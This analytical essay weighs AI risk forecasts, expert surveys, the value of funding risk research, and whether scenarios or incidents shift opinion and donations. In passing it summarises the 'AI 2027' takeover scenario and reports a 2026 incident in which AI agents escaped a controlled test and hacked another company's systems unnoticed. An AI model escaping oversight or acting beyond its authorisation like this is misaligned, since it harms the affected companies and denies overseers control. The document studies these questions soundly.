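These experts also seem to expect too little progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. This test is weak evidence.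 A reader of the post noted that the score came from 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The result is still consistent with the tournament's.

On at least one measure, superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how many hours the tasks take skilled humans. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when a system would succeed at eight-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

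Recent surveys give risk figures that are hard to compare, because "catastrophe" means something different in each. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked the panel in May and June 2026 about a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gathered the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. An older but much larger survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reached 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023.

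| Survey | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median expert: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage in one event, by 2050 | Median expert: 62%; median superforecaster: 70% |
| MIT | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion of damage or comparable harm to society, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
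| Grace and colleagues | Outcomes as bad as human extinction | Between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on the question |

People who hear the MIT result quoted as a 10 per cent chance of "catastrophe" may think of extinction, though a $100 billion loss would be enough to count as one.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research. He declined, and told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared AI. By contrast, 59 people attending a 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median probability of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent loss of human control by 2100. People choose such careers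 partly because they think the risk is high, so their answers are weak evidence of what an unselected group of experts would think.

Even a careful survey can measure the wrong thing. The panel's first report appeared to give a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. In November 2025, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that respondents had been asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, judge progress to have been rapid. An expert who thought rapid progress impossible, but was sure that a quarter of the panel would judge it to have happened, should have answered 25 per cent. The institute corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing it.

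### From benchmarks to extinction

The tournament gives little support for trusting forecasters more about extinction if they are better at predicting AI progress. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

Test scores, such as those in mathematics, settle little because they don't bear directly on what would happen after someone built an extremely capable AI system. The chance of extinction by AI is the chance that someone builds such a system, multiplied by the chance that this leads to extinction. Suppose an expert puts these at 90 and 3.3 per cent, and a superforecaster puts them at 60 and 0.6 per cent. Their estimates of extinction risk are then about 3 and 0.4 per cent, close to the tournament medians. If progress convinces both that such a system is certain to arrive, their estimates become 3.3 and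 0.6 per cent. The expert was right about the technology, but the two still differ by a factor of more than five because they disagree mainly about what would happen afterwards.

The pace of progress matters more if people think speed itself is dangerous, as the panel does. In the institute's 2026 survey, both optimists and pessimists said that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. Suppose an expert accepts the median figures of 2 per cent for slower progress and 10 per cent for rapid progress, and for simplicity considers only those two cases. If she gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, her overall estimate is 3.6 per cent. If she learns that she has underestimated progress and raises that chance to 60 per cent, her estimate becomes 6.8 per cent. But the new estimate is only as reliable as the 2 and 10 per cent figures, which nobody has been able to test.

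### Expensive restrictions and cheap research

The forecasts are therefore too weak to justify an expensive restriction by themselves. A government that would ban a technology if the risk were 3 per cent but not if it were 0.3 per cent can't find out which it is by asking forecasters. It would need other grounds, such as tests showing that a particular system does dangerous things. Governments already act on particular systems. The institute notes that the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

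Research that would reduce the uncertainty needs much less evidence to justify it than a restriction does. Suppose a government is considering a restriction that costs 100 billion dollars. If the danger is real, doing nothing costs an expected 600 billion, all of which the restriction would prevent. If the danger isn't real, the restriction is a waste. The government puts the chance that the danger is real at 10 per cent, so doing nothing costs 60 billion on average, and it should not restrict. If a study could first establish whether the danger was real, the government would restrict only if it was, at an average cost of 10 billion. The study is therefore worth 50 billion dollars, which economists call the value of information, even though the restriction is not worth imposing on current evidence.

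The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, in billions of dollars.

| Chance that the danger is real | Best choice without the study | Average cost without the study | Average cost with the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do nothing | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | Do nothing | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 50% | Restrict | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 95% | Restrict | 100 | 95 | 5 |

The restriction makes sense only if the chance is above one in six. A study that costs less than 5 billion dollars is worth funding at any chance from 1 to 95 per cent. If forecasters' estimates span that whole range, they don't help in deciding whether to restrict, but the disagreement is no reason to refuse the study.

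Real studies are sometimes wrong. If this one detects a real danger 80 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, its value, assuming a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, falls from 50 billion dollars to 31 billion. The study is worth nothing if it raises the alarm equally often whether or not the danger is real, if its answer comes too late, or if the government would do the same thing whatever the answer.

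Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments should spend more on studying AI's risks. *AI as Normal Technology* compares the fear that AI systems will pursue disastrous goals to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. In both cases, the risk may turn out to be zero, and research can clarify it. Narayanan and Kapoor are less hopeful about ending the wider dispute, since they expect the two camps' differences in outlook to persist whatever the evidence shows.

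These critics would also fund different studies from the ones many AI safety researchers want. They complain that current work concentrates on what AI systems can do, and that almost nobody has studied how criminals and hostile states actually use them. A study of that use could be excellent value for a government deciding how to protect hospitals from hackers, but a donor would learn very little from it about whether a future system could escape its makers' control.

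## Whether concrete scenarios and incidents change minds

If Kruel was right that people find the threat from AI too vague to act on, they should respond to a detailed account of how the catastrophe would happen, or to real incidents of AI systems getting out of control. They have since had both. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published "AI 2027", a story of the near future that can end with AI killing everyone. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped a test and broke into a company's computers.

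### Vague about what?

People who call a threat vague may mean that they don't know how it would come about, how likely it is, or what anyone could do about it. An amateur playing a chess champion can be sure she will lose without knowing which moves will beat her. We know how a nuclear war would kill people, but not how likely one is. Geologists can describe a giant eruption at Yellowstone and estimate its probability, but have no proven way to prevent one.

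A donor's decision depends most directly on what her money could do to prevent a catastrophe. She doesn't need to know the details of the catastrophe if she has good reason to think a programme would lower the risk whatever they are. Halting the development of more powerful AI systems might do this.

The details can still help her indirectly. If she learns that a catastrophe would probably begin with an AI system copying itself onto outside computers, she can ask whether a research group is working on ways to stop that.

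### Why a detailed story seems more likely

A more detailed scenario can seem more probable when it isn't. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda to 142 students as an outspoken, very bright woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose it. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

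Professionals made the same mistake. At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14 and 0.47 per cent, respectively. Adding the invasion could only make the prediction less probable, but it also gave the forecasters a reason for the break, and the second group's average estimate was over three times the first's.

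Some critics think people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". That may explain some of the answers about Linda, but not the forecasters' estimates, since each forecaster saw only one version. The fallacy does become rarer when people count cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, 25 per cent did.

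An AI scenario with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened, has only an 11 per cent chance of coming true as written. A sceptic who points this out has not shown that the general risk is low, because a catastrophe could also happen in ways the scenario leaves out.

Listing those other ways also affects people's estimates. In experiments Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death had a given cause. Some judged a whole category of causes, while others judged its parts separately.

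| Category | Estimate for the whole | Estimates for the parts | Sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | Heart disease 22%, cancer 18%, other 33% | 73% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | Accident 32%, homicide 10%, other 11% | 53% |

Over nine in ten American deaths had natural causes. Listing specific causes made the students' estimates of natural deaths more accurate, because it reminded them of diseases they had overlooked, but it also raised their estimates of unnatural deaths, which were already too high. Someone who raises her estimate of AI risk after reading a list of possible disasters may therefore be correcting an oversight or adding to an exaggeration, and she probably can't tell which from how it feels.

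People also overlook what a list omits. In a study published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and people attributed about 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, that share should have risen to about 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent. A reader absorbed in one AI scenario may similarly neglect the futures it doesn't describe, including safe ones.

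### "AI 2027" and the experts

"AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In one ending, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, and in 2030 its AI kills humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down, consults outside experts and switches to systems whose reasoning people can monitor, and humanity survives. The story describes how a catastrophe might happen and suggests a remedy, but a story can't show that the remedy would work.

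No published experiment seems to have tested how "AI 2027" affects its readers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the study of campaign messages in which the extinction message came last, suggests that the scenario won brief media attention but that the public found it unrealistic because people have little feel for exponential growth, but it did not test this. YouGov found that Americans' concern about AI ending humanity rose after March 2025. The scenario may have contributed, but so may anything else that happened in AI that spring.

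The closest thing to a test used a similar text. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after reading a short, randomly assigned passage. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at science than the best human scientists. One passage came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future. The others were Stuart Russell's summary of why AI might escape control, Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies and, for comparison, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

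Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. People responded to the vivid scenario much as they did to the WIRED article. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

The experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Given how much their opinions varied, two groups' final answers would have had to differ by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale for the difference to be statistically significant. Five minutes of reading would rarely change a specialist's opinion that much.

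Field's explanation for the experts' disagreement also suggests why stories might fail to change minds. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, and others as an agent that people may be unable to control. Of the participants who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suspects that sceptics are often unfamiliar with the research, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool will think a story about scheming machines is wrong from the start, so adding detail won't persuade her.

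About 90 per cent of the people Field invited did not respond, and none of the questions was about funding.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more personal presentation had more effect. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares matched the before-and-after answers of 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey both times.

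| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that AI extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |
| Average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Very or completely confident in that estimate | 17% | 28% |

Agreement rose from 93 to 96 per cent, a difference of two people, while strong agreement rose by about eleven people. Nearly everyone already agreed, so the survey mainly shows agreement becoming stronger.

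The audience was unusual. The organisers had advertised the event mostly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and a bookshop's mailing list, and people chose to come. Forty-seven per cent of the matched group said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or were experts on it. Before Soares spoke, the group's median estimate of the risk was between 40 and 60 per cent. AI researchers who answered almost the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent, although the Harvard survey also told people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. About half of the 180 people present did not complete both surveys. There was no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the study.

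The most informative result is that nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The newcomers' confidence also rose by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They may have understood a real argument for the first time, or a good story may have made them overconfident. The survey results fit either explanation.

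Nor can it isolate vagueness as a cause of reluctance, because the event also raised people's probability estimates.

### Randomised trials of messages

A few headlines about extinction can make people think it more possible. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for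 the number of tests.

Participants still thought AI was much more likely to cause the present harms, whichever headlines they had seen. The experiments compared different topics rather than vaguer and more detailed accounts of the same topic, so they can't show whether detail matters.

The campaign-message test has the same difficulty. Respondents each saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, perhaps because they named a means of killing people. But one of the most story-like messages, about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the overall result for the mental health theme. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* concludes that the subject of a message mattered more than how it was written. If so, making extinction more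 vivid may do less to mobilise people than talking about jobs. The test also ranks messages only against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message might persuade people.

The best test of concreteness is *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), though it wasn't about AI risk. Participants answered questions about their lives, and language models then drafted the beginning of a story about an event that might happen to them. Participants spent several minutes continuing the story, with suggestions from the models as they typed. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about cuts to science funding that left the participant waiting 14 months for a medical specialist. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the participant's daily life. For comparison, some people read an expert's story on the same subject, and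 others used the same tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Participants who wrote about themselves felt that both risks were closer than those who read the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on support for government action was much less consistent. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations, so a typical participant who wrote about themselves was more supportive than about 70 per cent of those who read the expert's story. Support for science funding rose by only 0.16, and the difference from participants who did the unrelated writing could have been due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less political, but they also measured support differently in the two experiments.

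The satellite result gives some support to the view that vagueness holds people back. The study covered a technological danger that participants had not experienced, and it measured, among other things, how highly they ranked spending on it. However, nobody had to pay anything. A story about a satellite failure can also describe people living through it and their ordinary lives afterwards, which a story about human extinction cannot do.

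Nothing in the method makes people more receptive to real dangers than to imaginary ones. The researchers include a ready-made example in which gravity stops working. If a few minutes of writing can make that feel close, then the fact that an event feels close is not evidence that it is likely or that spending money would prevent it.

### The incidents of 2026

Real events are better evidence than stories because nobody can invent them to suit an argument. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI revealed in the summer of 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first. AI researchers issued public warnings that September.

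There was some reason to expect concrete cases to provoke a reaction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that public searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero for years, through open letters and international summits, and became prominent only in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. Those cases had named victims and were easy for parents to imagine.

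Only a few polls allow a comparison over time. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports the longest comparison, from a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 3,526 registered voters that ended on 5 October 2026. The last row of the table comes from a smaller Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, whose August baseline was taken after the hacking.

| Opinion | Earlier | Later |
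|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (CNA) | About the same, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| The government should not use AI to choose military targets (CNA) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (The Straits Times) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |

The first row comes closest to testing the incidents' effect on opinion, and it shows no change. The poll could have detected one, since opinion about military targets moved by eight points over the same period. Perhaps people who already thought AI could get out of control saw the hacking as confirmation, and the others thought it too minor to matter. The three-point rise in the last row is no larger than the September poll's margin of error, as reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*, and a comparison between two such polls is even less certain.

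YouGov found that since 2023, concern about the end of humanity has risen among liberals and stayed flat among conservatives. The incidents also can't easily explain this split, because both groups could read the same news.

Other polls measured opinion only after the incidents. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll in which 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Many people evidently expect AI to repeat what it did in the summer but don't conclude that it will kill everyone.

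The one sign of changed behaviour comes from Britain, where almost one in four adults told the pollster Opinium that warnings about AI had led them to use it less or stop, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. The changes were self-reported, and people were reacting to warnings rather than to the hacking.

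None of this evidence can show that the incidents changed people's minds, because other events could also have done so. Between August 2025 and October 2026, companies released more capable models, researchers resigned in protest, and AI became an issue in the American midterm elections. A survey that questions a few new people every day could compare those it reached just before news of an incident with those it reached just after. But the survey that found a political shift in December 2024 questioned only 11 people a day, so even with a month of answers on each side, it would miss most changes smaller than about eight percentage points.

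The evidence about funding is even weaker. No published donation figures seem to compare gifts to AI risk work before and after the incidents, and no budget allows a clear comparison either. The American government's main response in September was to issue voluntary principles for six companies, with no stated penalty for ignoring them, and Congress had passed no new safeguards by early October. A charity could find out more by sending half its supporters an appeal that described the hacking and the other half the same appeal without that description, then comparing what they gave.

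### What a hacking incident is evidence for

The hacking shows that AI systems can act beyond what people have authorised and do real damage before anyone notices. That counts against the view that AI does only what its users ask. It doesn't show whether more capable systems would resist being shut down, whether they could obtain the means to kill everyone, or whether companies will fix the problem first. An incident may even make a catastrophe less likely, if it frightens companies into taking more care.

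How much the incident should change someone's estimate depends on what they expected. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people will eventually fail to control AI, and a 10 per cent chance of extinction if they do. Her baseline risk is 1 per cent. Suppose she also thought an incident like this had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now if control was going to fail, and a 60 per cent chance if it wasn't. The incident then raises her probability of failure to 14 per cent and her baseline risk to 1.4 per cent. If she had instead given it only a 5 per cent chance in a world where control holds, those figures would rise to 67 per cent and 6.7 per cent. The incident should therefore have the most effect on people who were sure that nothing like it would happen.

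If she also gives the billion-dollar programme a one in ten chance of removing a hundredth of the risk, then before the incident she would have expected her 1,000 dollars to save 0.08 lives through the programme, compared with 0.2 through the health charity. The smaller revision raises the 0.08 to 0.11, so she should still choose the health charity. The larger one raises it to 0.53, so she should switch to the programme.

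Better evidence about the programme could also make her switch. If tests of a new safeguard raised her confidence in the programme from one in ten to three in ten, her donation would save 0.24 lives even if the baseline risk stayed at 1 per cent.
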